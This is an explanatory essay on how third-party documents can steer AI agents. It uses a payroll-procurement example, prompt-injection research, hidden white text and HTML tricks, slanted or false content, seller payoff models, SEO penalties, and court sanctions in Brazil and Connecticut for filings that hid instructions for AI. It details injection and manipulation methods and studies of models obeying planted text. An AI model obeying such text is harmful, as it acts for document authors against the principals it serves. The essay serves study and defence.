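# Why documents written by third parties are a hazard for AI agents

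## How an agent reads a document and why the text can steer it

An AI agent is a language model that reads material and uses tools to act on someone's behalf, such as by sending email, buying goods or running code. A company can ask an agent to choose a product based on suppliers' brochures, and a recruiter can have one sort job applications. Outsiders write much of what an agent reads, and some of them benefit if it decides a particular way. The agent cannot reliably distinguish information from instructions in their text, or honest claims from slanted ones.

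An agent's *principals* are the parties whose instructions it should follow. These are normally the developer that trained the model, the *deployer* (the organisation that sets up the agent and chooses its data and tools) and the user. A *third-party document* is any text the agent reads that no principal wrote, such as a web page, an email, a file, or the description or output of one of the agent's own tools. An *interested author* is someone who writes such a document and gains or loses by what the agent decides.

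Suppose a company of 80 people, with staff in Britain and Ireland, needs payroll software. The finance manager asks an agent to choose among three suppliers. Supplier A has sent a PDF proposal, Supplier B has a web page with its prices, and Supplier C has emailed a Word file. The company's IT department, which is the deployer here, has connected the agent to the web, company email and the payment system, so it can look up what the company spends now and pay a deposit to the chosen supplier. All three suppliers are interested authors, which is normal for companies selling a product.

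### From a supplier's page to a payment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes an agent's model from its tools and its harness in its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The harness is the software that manages prompts, tool access and the order of steps. The model produces only text, so it cannot open a web page or move money itself. The harness acts on some of that text.

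To read Supplier B's page, the model writes a request for it, and the harness fetches the page as HTML, the code a browser would use to display it. A text extractor then pulls out the words and discards most of the rest. The harness adds those words to the model's context window, the stretch of text, limited in length, from which the model computes what it writes next. The window already holds the deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the finance manager's request and anything the agent has read so far, which may include Supplier A's proposal and some company email.

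The model produces its output from all this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The output may be a sentence for the finance manager or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and fills in the details. A call to the payment tool, for example, would include a payee and an amount. The harness recognises the tool call and runs it, which sends the money. It then adds the payment system's response to the context window, and the model continues from there.

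The Frontier Model Forum points out that tools return their content directly into the context in which the model reasons, while the agent's actions pass out through the harness. A payment call has the same form whether the model wrote it because of a line on Supplier B's page or because the finance manager wanted to pay, so a harness that checks only the form will run both. The page's text can still be in the context when the agent opens the mailbox and fills in the payment. If the agent keeps a memory between tasks, a false premise can remain there after the document it came from is gone.

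### One sequence of tokens

At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

In the payroll case, the first few hundred of those tokens might come from the deployer, the next fifty from the finance manager and the next two thousand from Supplier B. The formula has no term for who wrote what. Sentences from the finance manager and Supplier B enter it in the same way, and either can raise the probability that the next tokens spell out a payment. Nothing in the sequence enforces which part is a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that there is no "data" or "instructions" inside a language model, only the next token.

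Programmers ran into this problem before agents were common. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an order to write something else, and GPT-3 followed it. Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the weakness prompt injection and traced it to developers joining their own instructions and the user's text into one string before sending it to the model. He hoped for an interface that accepted instructions and data separately, as databases do to prevent a similar attack called SQL injection. In an April 2023 update, he called such an interface extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the then-current architecture.

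In a *direct prompt injection*, the person typing into the system misdirects it. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) examined attacks in which the user is innocent. Once a model fetches web pages or email, a stranger with no access to the system can leave instructions where the model is likely to retrieve them. They named this *indirect prompt injection*, meaning an instruction placed in a third-party document to make the model obey the document's author instead of its principal. Their demonstrations, on the GPT-4 version of Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own test applications, are now dated, but the term is still used. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve the candidate for interview.

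Developers have since added role tags to the context that chat models receive, which mark whether a stretch of text comes from the system prompt, the user, the model itself or a tool. They train the model to follow instructions under the user tag and to use text under the tool tag, such as a web page, without obeying it. But the tags are tokens in the same stream as the tool output, so a malicious tool result can imitate them, as Zhan, Song and colleagues observe in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026). The model also treats text according to its tag only as far as it has learned to do so. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed a formal definition of the separation between instructions and data, and a proxy measure that needs no access to a model's internals.

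Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that how a text sounded outweighed its role tag in the internal activity of four open-weight models. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal activity, which tag a passage was under. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then put users' words from 200 real conversations under the tool tag and ran the classifier on them. Across the four models, it classified those words as user text with an average probability of 76 to 88%, and as tool output with no more than 20%.

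Ye and colleagues also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model registered the planted command least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it did so most strongly. The four models they probed are of moderate size (20 to 120 billion parameters), so the figures may not apply to the strongest commercial systems. They then attacked a set of OpenAI models from 2025 without probing their internals. Plain planted commands succeeded only 0 to 2% of the time on all but one small open model. Success rose to between 56 and 70% when the planted text also imitated the style of the model's own reasoning, so a model can learn to resist familiar attacks without learning to track where text comes from.

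### What a person sees and what the model receives

A finance manager who opens Supplier B's page in a browser does not read the same text as the agent. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) shows where the difference arises. It describes a small test that Saxton, an engineer, ran on the multi-agent system he runs at home. In September 2026 he put up a fake council page about bin collections and planted six instructions for AI readers in it, one each in an HTML comment (a note in the code that browsers do not display), a block that the page's style rules hide, white text on a white background, the description attached to an image, a one-pixel element, and a visible note to AI assistants.

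A text extractor keeps the text in a page's code but ignores the style rules for colour, size and visibility, so it keeps white text too. Here it removed the comment and the image description but passed the other four instructions to the model as ordinary page text. A human visitor could have seen one of those four. The visitor would have seen that the annual subscription cost £52, while the model received that price and, further down, an instruction to tell the user that the subscription was free.

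Saxton's agents gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. He tested one page on his own set-up, so the result is an illustration, not a measurement, and what gets through surely varies with the extractor. *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the study counts HTML comments among the places where attackers can hide instructions for agents, though the comment on Saxton's page never reached his agents. The article also describes agents as following hidden text "without hesitation", which is too strong as a general statement, since Saxton's did not. Greshake and colleagues had already found in 2023 that instructions on an open web page could affect the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser even when the user couldn't see them.

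According to *PDF support*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, the system turns each page of a PDF into an image, extracts the text, and gives the model both. If Supplier A's proposal contains text that no human reader can see, the model also receives the page as a human would see it, though it may not notice the mismatch. Anthropic's help page *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude?* explains that in the Claude app, PDFs longer than 100 pages and all documents in other formats go in as text only, so Supplier C's Word file would arrive without any picture of its layout.

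Extraction can also lose information that a person would see, even when nobody meant to hide it. If Supplier B publishes its table of plan limits as an image, an agent working from extracted text won't learn that the cheapest plan covers at most 50 employees.

### Commanding, persuading and misinforming

An author can steer an agent by commanding it, persuading it with content that is slanted but true, or misinforming it. The last two require no orders or hidden text, so they look less like an attack. Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that biased, misleading or false information is enough, and that defences which search for hidden commands are ineffective against it.

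Supplier B *commands* if its page includes an instruction, visible or not, for AI assistants to rank Supplier B first. OpenAI's explainer on prompt injection describes a close parallel, in which an agent looking for an apartment recommends a listing that fits the user's preferences less well than another would. The payroll agent can do more damage because it also has access to the mailbox and the payment system. Supplier B could use the same kind of line to instruct it to forward a rival's quote or pay the deposit at once.

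Supplier B *persuades* if every sentence on its page is true but the page as a whole misleads. It might compare its cheapest plan with Supplier A's most expensive one, praise its own service at length and mention the cancellation fee once, near the end. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, ABxLab, which varied prices, ratings, product order and short textual nudges and found large, predictable shifts in what several agents chose. Buyers should respond to prices and ratings, so praise with no checkable content is a clearer test of persuasion. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested such praise in the descriptions from which agents pick their tools. In one small model, piling up praise raised from 16% to 51% the share of picks that went to a tool whose numeric limit was too low for the request, a mistake similar to buying a 50-employee plan for 80 people. Praise never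 shifted picks towards a tool with the wrong coverage. Both findings come from analysis after the fact, not from a planned comparison.

Supplier B *misinforms* if it falsely states that its software files Irish payroll taxes. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily agents adopt such statements. Agents were given claims to check and ten retrieved passages for each, some of which had been replaced with false ones. Without tampering, the agents reached a wrong verdict 7.9% of the time. With one false passage in ten, the rate was 40.2%, excluding cases in which the agent declined to judge, and with three it was 55.8%. Passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled agents more often (54.8%) than formal, citation-heavy ones (42.4%) or rumours (36.9%). The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others from 2024, so the rates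 are out of date. The order of the styles may still matter, because a plain sentence about Irish taxes contains nothing that looks like manipulation.

More recent work suggests that plain statements can work better than orders. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) cites a study by Caville and colleagues in which declarative claims outperformed injected directives when the retrieved sources were held fixed. It also cites a study by Luo and Chen in which a single polluted page moved up to 27% of consumer recommendations to a product that does not exist. Security researchers call it *preference manipulation* when someone writes text to make a model choose their product or side, with or without an explicit instruction. All three of Supplier B's options can serve this purpose.

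If models never obeyed instructions in third-party documents, Supplier B's order to rank it first would fail. Its lopsided price comparison and its false sentence about Irish taxes would still work, because the agent needs to use what suppliers write about price and features to choose payroll software. The rule that tool text may inform but not command doesn't prevent the text from misinforming. Fact-checking, in turn, wouldn't stop an order to pay a deposit, because the order contains no factual claim to check.

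*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that search and write reports, finds that methods for separating instructions from data are ineffective against manipulations that "contain no instructions at all". It also cites a test in which filters for odd-looking text, content classifiers and automatic paraphrasing caught none of the manipulations that worked through meaning. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as agents. They often resisted planted text, but they flagged it as manipulation far more readily when it targeted their objective. When they resisted attacks of that kind, Sonnet 4.5 flagged 69.2% of them and GLM-5 flagged 37.5%. They were least likely to flag text that misstated the facts of the situation or what the agent had observed. Marking off untrusted text inside the prompt, a common defence, made both models less likely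 to follow text aimed at their objective but had mixed effects on most of the other kinds.

Attackers also mix the methods. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), newer models have become less vulnerable to bare commands, and the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, which tricks people by making a request look legitimate. Supplier B might send an email that mentions in passing that the finance manager has already approved the deposit. This statement is false, but it can have the same effect as a command. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested detectors on 8,400 emails, arranged in pairs that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, that clause claimed an authority that the user had not granted. Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, scored 0.59 at telling the two versions apart, on a scale where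 guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. To do better, a detector would need information about what the finance manager had actually approved, and the email does not contain it.

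## What the authors of documents gain by steering an agent

Supplier B and a thief could use the same techniques on the payroll agent for different purposes. The thief wants an action the finance manager would never approve, such as a payment to the thief's own account. Supplier B wants the company to buy its software, which is one of the three outcomes the manager asked the agent to choose between.

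Security engineers plan defences around a *threat model*, a description of who an attacker is, what they want, what they can change and what they know. The thief is an outside attacker who often struggles to get text in front of the agent, because nobody asked for it. An interested author, such as a supplier, rarely has that problem, because the agent can't compare three suppliers without reading what they sent. The IT department therefore can't just block their documents.

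In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) set out a threat model in which an adversary owns a web page or a plugin (an outside service that a chatbot can call), can put any text there, and wants the model to favour it over competitors, preferably without the user noticing. They assume that the text reaches the model. A web page's owner must first use ordinary search optimisation to achieve this, but a supplier invited to bid can skip that step.

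Supplier B controls only its own page. It can't edit the system prompt or Supplier A's proposal, though it can write about Supplier A on its own page. It can't see the manager's request, but it can guess most of what a payroll buyer would ask and test its page on the commercial models its customers are likely to use. Guessing was easy on the open web in 2024 because, for most of the queries that Nestaas and colleagues tried, Microsoft's Bing Copilot searched for the same terms and read the same pages. A site owner could therefore have learned in advance which searches to target.

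A safeguard that blocks payments to unfamiliar accounts would stop the thief but not Supplier B, because buying from Supplier B is allowed. Supplier B can also call its text marketing, often correctly. Conventional search optimisation treats matching the customer's words as good practice. If people search for the best and cheapest smartphone, a shop that describes its phones in those words is likely to do well with a model, even if the description is false. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, call authority claims in product copy legitimate when they rest on real evidence, a grey area when they use vague phrases such as "clinically proven", and potential false advertising when they cite invented studies. An inflated claim could also pass for carelessness, because poorly written tool descriptions are common. *Advertising to Agents* cites a review of 856 tool descriptions that found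 at least one quality problem in 97.1% of them.

### What one author stands to gain

An author's expected gain from steering agents is roughly

$$N \times \Delta p \times m - c - q \times F$$

Here *N* is the number of decisions the text reaches, and Δ*p* is how much the text adds to the chance that an agent chooses the author. The profit margin on each extra sale is *m*, and *c* is the cost of writing and testing the text. The chance that someone catches the author is *q*, and *F* is what the author then loses in fines, listings or reputation.

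Take a company that sells phone chargers (all the figures here are invented). In a year, agents read its product page in the course of 10,000 purchases. A new paragraph raises its chance of winning each one by two percentage points, and it makes $30 on each sale. The paragraph costs $100 to write, and there is a 5% chance that the marketplace notices and suspends the company, which would cost it $20,000:

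$$10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times \$30 - \$100 - 0.05 \times \$20{,}000 = \$4{,}900$$

The company would still recover its costs if the paragraph added less than 0.4 of a percentage point, or if the chance of getting caught rose to almost 30%. Even the full two points would be hard for a buyer to notice. If a buyer ran its agent 100 times with the paragraph and 100 times without, it would expect about two more choices in the company's favour with the paragraph, a difference that could easily be chance.

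An author can also gain through *m*. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cites simulated bargaining in which seller agents told to anchor (open with a figure that pulls the final price towards it) got higher prices.

When a single large contract is at stake, the risk of discovery can make a hidden command worth less to a supplier than a slanted price comparison. Suppose that a supplier would earn $400,000 from a payroll contract with a big employer, and that a hidden command to the employer's agent raises its chance of winning by ten points, at a cost of $500. If someone finds the command, the supplier loses $500,000 of future business. At a 5% chance of discovery, the command has an expected value of $14,500. But the losing bidders have good reason to read the winning proposal closely, and at a 20% chance of discovery the supplier would expect to lose $60,500. If a slanted price comparison also costs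 $500 and adds only four points, but carries no penalty, it is worth $15,500. A rational supplier would therefore often choose it over the hidden command, even if the chance of discovery were only 5%.

For an anonymous attacker, *F* is close to zero. Suppose someone plants an instruction on a page that 10,000 agents read, it works on one agent in a thousand, and each success brings in $200. After $100 of costs, the attacker makes $1,900. Whether *q* is 5% or 95% hardly matters, unless someone discovers the attack early enough to take the page down and cut *N*. Defenders therefore have to make such attacks rarer, less effective, less lucrative or more expensive. Supplier B, by contrast, has its name on its document and wants a contract, so a penalty can at least reach it.

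### The 2024 experiments

Nestaas and colleagues called text of this kind a preference manipulation attack and tested it on commercial products in 2024. The models they tested are now out of date, so the numbers don't describe current ones, but later work builds on these experiments.

Researchers put up 50 web pages for made-up cameras, books and news stories on their own domain, and hid instructions to the model in some of them, for example in tiny white text. They then asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity, another AI search engine, to look for products on that domain and recommend one. In the simplest test, Bing chose between two comparable cameras. It recommended both every time when neither page contained hidden instructions. When one page did, Bing recommended that page's camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Since Bing already recommended both cameras every time without the attack, the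 whole difference came from it recommending the other camera less often.

Bing also compared the made-up cameras with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. It recommended a made-up camera 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% with one, slightly more often than the real cameras (57.9%). In the charger example, a gain of 25.4 points would be worth $76,200 before costs. That overstates what a seller could have earned, because not every recommendation leads to a sale and the queries named the test domain, which a real shopper wouldn't do.

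To check whether the method worked without that help, the researchers added a hidden note to their own lab's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the lab. They then asked several models about the lab as an ordinary user would. Perplexity's default model and GPT-4 Omni each read the page in eight trials and repeated the claim every time. Claude 3 Opus read it in seven trials and also repeated the claim every time. The test was small and its subject obscure, but it used pages that ordinary searches found.

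Attacks that promoted plugins needed different wording. The researchers described several news plugins to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus and recorded which ones the models called. Ordinary praise for a plugin didn't sway the models, but wildly exaggerated claims about it or its competitors did, without any instruction to choose it. These attacks made a plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be selected as a comparable competitor, and in some cases raised its selection rate from 0% to over 90%. *Advertising to Agents* later found that ordinary praise did shift a small model's choices.

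An attacker could also plant text on someone else's page. Text planted on one news site got Bing to cite only a different newspaper, the one the attack favoured, at most 25% of the time, while direct attacks on product pages succeeded 95 to 100% of the time. In 80% of the successes, though, Bing never mentioned the page that carried the text. The favoured newspaper could have denied involvement, which lowers *q* in the payoff formula.

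Nestaas and colleagues reported the problem to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was building more protection. Newer models have done better against some of these methods. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents buy from businesses, tested both sales psychology and injected commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected by either, while less capable models often sent all their payments to the manipulative seller.

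### When every seller does it

Δ*p* depends on what rivals write, although the payoff formula treats it as fixed. If Supplier A and Supplier B both claim to be the best, neither gains much over the other. Nestaas and colleagues compare this to a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each party does better by attacking, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither did.

Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, gives payoffs for two equal suppliers. If neither attacks, they split the market. If only one attacks, it succeeds with probability *p*, and success wins it the whole market. If both attack and succeed, they split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its size, because manipulated answers drive customers away. The table shows what each supplier earns in a year, Supplier A first, using invented figures again: the market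 is worth $100,000, *p* is 0.5, β is 0.4 and an attack costs $5,000.

| | Supplier B holds back | Supplier B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier A holds back** | $50,000, $50,000 | $25,000, $70,000 |
| **Supplier A attacks** | $70,000, $25,000 | $37,500, $37,500 |

Supplier A earns $20,000 more by attacking if Supplier B holds back, and $12,500 more if Supplier B attacks. The same is true for Supplier B, so both attack, and each earns $12,500 less than if both had held back. Of the $25,000 they lose between them, they spent $10,000 on the attacks, and the other $15,000 is business that has left the market.

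Nestaas and colleagues found this pattern when they asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four products and varied how many of the products' pages carried an attack. Adding an attack to a product's page helped that product regardless of how many rivals' pages already had one, but the search engines recommended all the products less often than when no page carried an attack. Claude 3 Opus, which they accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend any product when several pages carried attacks.

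False claims can start this kind of race even without hidden commands. Chu and Hou asked GPT-4o-mini (a 2024 model), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to choose among ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a known brand and nine from made-up brands. The models recommended the known brand every time. When one made-up brand added fabricated claims of clinical evidence, it got 80.2% of the recommendations and the known brand got 19.8%. When all nine added such claims, the known brand's share recovered to 93.8% and each made-up brand got about 0.7%. Made-up brands that didn't use the claims while others did got no recommendations.

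Chu and Hou call this a prisoner's dilemma, but it fits the definition only loosely. The made-up brands had no recommendations to begin with, so those that abstained lost nothing, and when all nine made the claims, they finished with slightly more than they'd had before. They were worse off only if the copy cost more than that small gain in market share was worth. A brand still has a clear reason to start, because authority language did as much for a product in their tests as a 15.3% price cut, and writing a sentence costs far less than cutting the price.

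In *Toolflation* (October 2026), Tang, Bai and colleagues ran the experiment with AI agents writing the tool descriptions. They took ten real tools that advertised Amazon data and ten that advertised Instagram data, and ran each one on every test question to find out what it could answer. Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite its description. The sellers' only objective was to get their tools selected more often, and their instructions mentioned neither exaggeration nor honesty. The buyers were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, working as coding agents.

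The descriptions claimed more over time in all 20 markets. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote them, about half of the claims had no support in the sample output the seller had seen, and the descriptions grew so alike that buyers mostly chose whichever tool was listed first. On Amazon, the share of questions buyers got answered fell from 89% to about 30%, close to what random choice would give. The other four seller models exaggerated much less. With those models, buyers' success never ended more than seven points below where it started, and it ended higher in 11 of 16 markets, so writing for agents can help buyers when the claims are mostly true.

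Buyers picked a tool for every question, so the sellers could only take business from one another. The best Amazon tool's share fell from about 63% to 11% under Gemini 3.8 Flash, and tools that could answer almost nothing won a quarter to two fifths of the choices on the two platforms. Buyers and the seller of the best tool lost out. The prisoner's dilemma is too optimistic a model here because it assumes that every seller would be better off under a truce. The seller of one Amazon tool, a database of seller contacts that couldn't answer any of the questions, would have gained nothing from a truce.

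Any vendor in this market could also publish false claims without meaning to or knowing it, just by asking an agent to improve its listing. Tang and colleagues found that adding one sentence to the sellers' instructions, telling them to claim only what their tools returned, kept the exaggeration mild under Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the vendor writes those instructions and may have no reason to add the sentence.

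### Whether sellers could hold back

Sellers who compete year after year have more reason for restraint than sellers who meet once, because a rival can retaliate. Hu models this as a repeated game. Both sellers hold back until one attacks, and after that both attack for ever. A number δ between 0 and 1 measures how much a seller cares about next year's profit compared with this year's. With the figures in the table, the first seller to attack gains $20,000 in the first year and then loses $12,500 in every later year. Restraint pays if

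$$\delta \ge \frac{p - 2c}{p + (1-\beta)p^2}$$

where *c* is the cost of an attack as a fraction of one year's market, here 0.05. The right-hand side comes to 0.615, so a seller would hold back if it valued a dollar of next year's profit at 62 cents or more. If attacks cost almost nothing, the threshold rises to 0.77.

A truce is therefore most likely when attacks are expensive, sellers are patient, and mutual attacks would seriously damage the market. Whether it holds depends on the least patient seller, or the one with the cheapest or most effective attacks. The model also assumes that sellers can see each other's attacks. Hu acknowledges that real sellers see only public signs, such as rankings and traffic, which would make a truce harder to keep. For example, a supplier that loses a tender may never see the winning proposal, so it could not check it for hidden white text.

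Hu also argues that making attacks less successful can increase the incentive to attack, and the formula allows this. Suppose both sellers have a δ of 0.6 and the rest of the example is unchanged. If attacks succeed 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.58 and the truce holds. If a defence cuts the success rate to 50%, the threshold rises to 0.615 and the truce breaks, because a long series of attacks would now do less damage and fear of that damage was what kept the sellers from attacking. At 30%, the threshold falls to 0.56 and the truce holds again.

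This result is narrow and applies only to truces. In the example, it changes the behaviour only of sellers whose δ lies between 0.58 and 0.615. It also depends on retaliation that never ends. Hu works out the case in which a rival retaliates only once for each attack. In that case, if the cost of an attack is fixed, a lower success rate always makes restraint easier. Where there is no truce to protect, as with an anonymous thief or a seller of useless tools, a less effective attack is worth less. So the model is not a reason for developers to leave AI systems easy to manipulate.

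Hu's further claim, that capping the success rate can be futile, is even weaker. Hu argues that an attacker who can choose how effective its attack is may prefer a moderate success rate anyway, so a cap above that rate changes nothing. But the formula uses the same success rate for both sellers, so an attacker that chooses a less effective attack also makes its rival's retaliation less effective, which no real seller could count on.

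Hu recommends making attacks less effective, raising their cost, and punishing them whether or not they succeed, all of which search engines have tried.

### What happened with search engines

Once search engines began to bring in customers, site owners had a reason to write for the machine that ranked them, a practice called search engine optimisation (SEO). Much of it is harmless, but some of the old methods would work just as well as attacks on an agent. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, notes that white text on a white background, an SEO trick 25 years ago, has now appeared in a US court filing. Google bans *keyword stuffing*, which packs a page with search terms, and *link farming*, which creates links to raise a site's ranking. It also bans *cloaking*, which it defines as presenting different content to users and search engines to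 manipulate rankings. Saxton's test page, which showed one subscription price to human visitors and another to AI readers, came close to cloaking.

Besides making each trick less effective, search engines penalized sites that cheated. In a March 2025 version of its spam policy, Google describes automated detection backed by human review and warns that offending sites may rank lower or disappear from results. In the payoff formula, automatic checks raise *q* for every site at once. Removal raises *F*, because a site that cheats to win one search loses its visitors from all the others. A site penalized by a human reviewer gets a notice and can ask Google to reconsider, so an owner who cleans up has a chance to recover.

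Such penalties matter mainly to businesses that want to keep their sites. For someone who can abandon a site and start another, *F* is again close to zero. Some spammers instead bought expired domains, such as one that once belonged to a medical site, and filled them with low-quality pages to exploit the domains' existing search rankings. Google (2024) introduced a rule against this in March 2024. Presumably new sites no longer ranked well enough, in which case earlier defences had raised *c*, since spammers now had to buy an established domain.

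The same contest now extends to AI answers, and Google counts attempts to manipulate the generative AI responses in its search engine as spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates that wording to 15 May 2026 and notes that it applies existing rules rather than creating new ones. By late June, the trade site Search Engine Roundtable had reported that Google had finished rolling out another spam update.

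This record suggests that the hazard comes back whenever a system ranks text written by the people it is ranking. How much the penalties reduced spam is less clear, because Google's policies list them but give no figures for their effect. Google was still writing new rules in 2024, which suggests that spam was still profitable for someone.

Language models also give authors options that search engines didn't. An attack on a model can push a competitor down directly, whereas Nestaas and colleagues knew of no clear way to do this in conventional search, apart from removing links to the competitor. A page also doesn't need a high rank for a model to read it. In half of the searches the researchers examined, Bing Copilot read at least one page from below the top ten, which few people would have scrolled down to see.

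The bigger difference is that Google can punish cheating more severely than a single customer can. It indexes billions of pages and can cut a cheating site off from most of its visitors. The operator of a tool store is in a similar position, and Tang and colleagues suggest that it should publish each tool's actual output alongside the vendor's description so that buyers could check the claims. The payroll company's IT department sees three documents, once, and Supplier A's PDF never passes through a search engine. If the agent catches a hidden command in the PDF, the company can reject the bid, but Supplier A can send the same file to its next customer.

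## Documents written by the party being judged

A supplier's bid is one of many documents in which someone makes their case to the person who will assess it. Claimants write their own petitions, researchers their own manuscripts and job applicants their own résumés. Like the payroll company, the assessor can't refuse these documents, but there are often too many to read closely. The assessor may therefore have a machine read them first and work from its summary, score or draft.

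An author can hide an instruction in a document where only an AI system will read it. Suppose a judge asks an AI system to summarise a 60-page petition, then reads only the summary and a few of the pages it cites. If the system follows a hidden instruction to favour the petitioner, the summary will be slanted and the judge will see nothing that shows why.

The parties being judged normally sign what they submit, so they can be penalized. In 2026, courts in Brazil and Connecticut imposed penalties for hidden text, although it had no effect in either case.

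### The petition in Parauapebas

In July 2025 a man who had operated farm machinery in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, sued his employer for overtime, hazard pay and other entitlements. His lawyers' petition contained an instruction, written in white on a white background, for any AI system to contest the petition only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other commands the system had received.

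Accounts differ on how a hidden command to AI was detected in a filing to a Brazilian labour court. Brazil's labour courts use Galileu, a generative AI tool that helps judges and their staff analyse filings and draft decisions. *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, a press account by TNOnline, reports that Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content. *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026), a news agency report, adds that the court then changed the font colour to read the command. The court that developed Galileu also credits the tool, in a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026). But Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an analysis for the Mato Grosso bar association, says the court noticed formal anomalies in the document. Both may be true, since Tarde's *Advogadas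 são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* reports that the judge decided only after a human check.

On 12 May 2026 the judge fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250, which was half the legal maximum. The line had harmed nobody, because the employer never answered the suit and there was no defence for it to weaken. The worker won part of what he had asked for. Sagin explains that the judge held the offence was complete once the lawyers filed a document containing the command, whatever happened next. He also set aside a rule that normally leaves it to the bar to discipline lawyers, because he thought it protected legitimate representation and not sabotage of the court. He didn't punish the client, who hadn't helped write the petition. Two days later the Pará bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days, according to O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende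 advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*.

The lawyers replied that they had wanted to protect their client from AI, and that the line concerned the employer's defence, which lawyers, not judges, write. The wording supports them on the second point, because contesting a petition is the defendant's job. But if the employer's lawyers had used AI, they might have filed a weak defence without knowing why it was weak. It is hard to see how the line could have protected the worker except by weakening that defence.

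### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who represented himself, sued the New York Bariatric Group in a Connecticut court in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* (Ward, 2026) describes what he called a final motion for default, which he filed on 24 July 2026. He had added instructions in white three-point type for any AI model to agree with the filing and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling against him as an error to correct. A second filing repeated some of these instructions.

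Two of Elliott's filings had more white space than his others because they contained text in white type, and the gaps led the court to look closely and find it. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* credits someone working for the court with the discovery, while Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, write that Judge Walter Spader himself noticed the gaps while reviewing the docket on paper. The court did not use AI to review filings. Kumar and Kumar (2026), in *When the Filing Talks to the Machine*, write that Spader had decided the motion from a printed copy, so the instructions had no effect on the ruling.

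Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott then hid more text, mostly jokes, and added another message on the morning of the hearing. Berman (2026) quotes at length from the decision of 6 August in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*. In the decision, Spader compares the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, a private message to the judge that the other side can't see or answer. He also asks readers to imagine a party arranging for an automated agent to communicate secretly with a juror.

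The comparison holds even though no AI at the court read the message. A party who slips a note under the judge's door has done wrong even if the judge never picks it up, and Spader, like the Brazilian judge, considered the attempt itself wrong. The comparison is weaker when the target is the opponent's AI, as it apparently was in Parauapebas, because the party is not secretly addressing the judge. That conduct looks more like tampering with the other side's files.

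The AI rules Connecticut introduced in June 2026 require filers to verify what AI produces, such as case citations, but don't mention text planted for AI to read. Spader therefore relied on the court's inherent authority and on long-standing duties of good faith and candour. He also cited the Parauapebas ruling because there was no American decision on the point, according to an October announcement by the Brazilian labour court, reported in Veja's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial*.

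Spader let the lawsuit continue but took away Elliott's permission to file electronically, so Elliott must now bring his filings to the clerk's office on paper. The restriction suits the offence because white text doesn't survive printing. Elliott told 404 Media that light-grey text could still survive it and reappear when a clerk scans the page. That's true, but a person reading the paper would then have some chance of seeing it too.

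404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, said it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. One run can't show that the text had no influence, and a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence. A proper test would submit the motion many times with the hidden text and many times without it, and compare the decisions.

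### How often courts find hidden text

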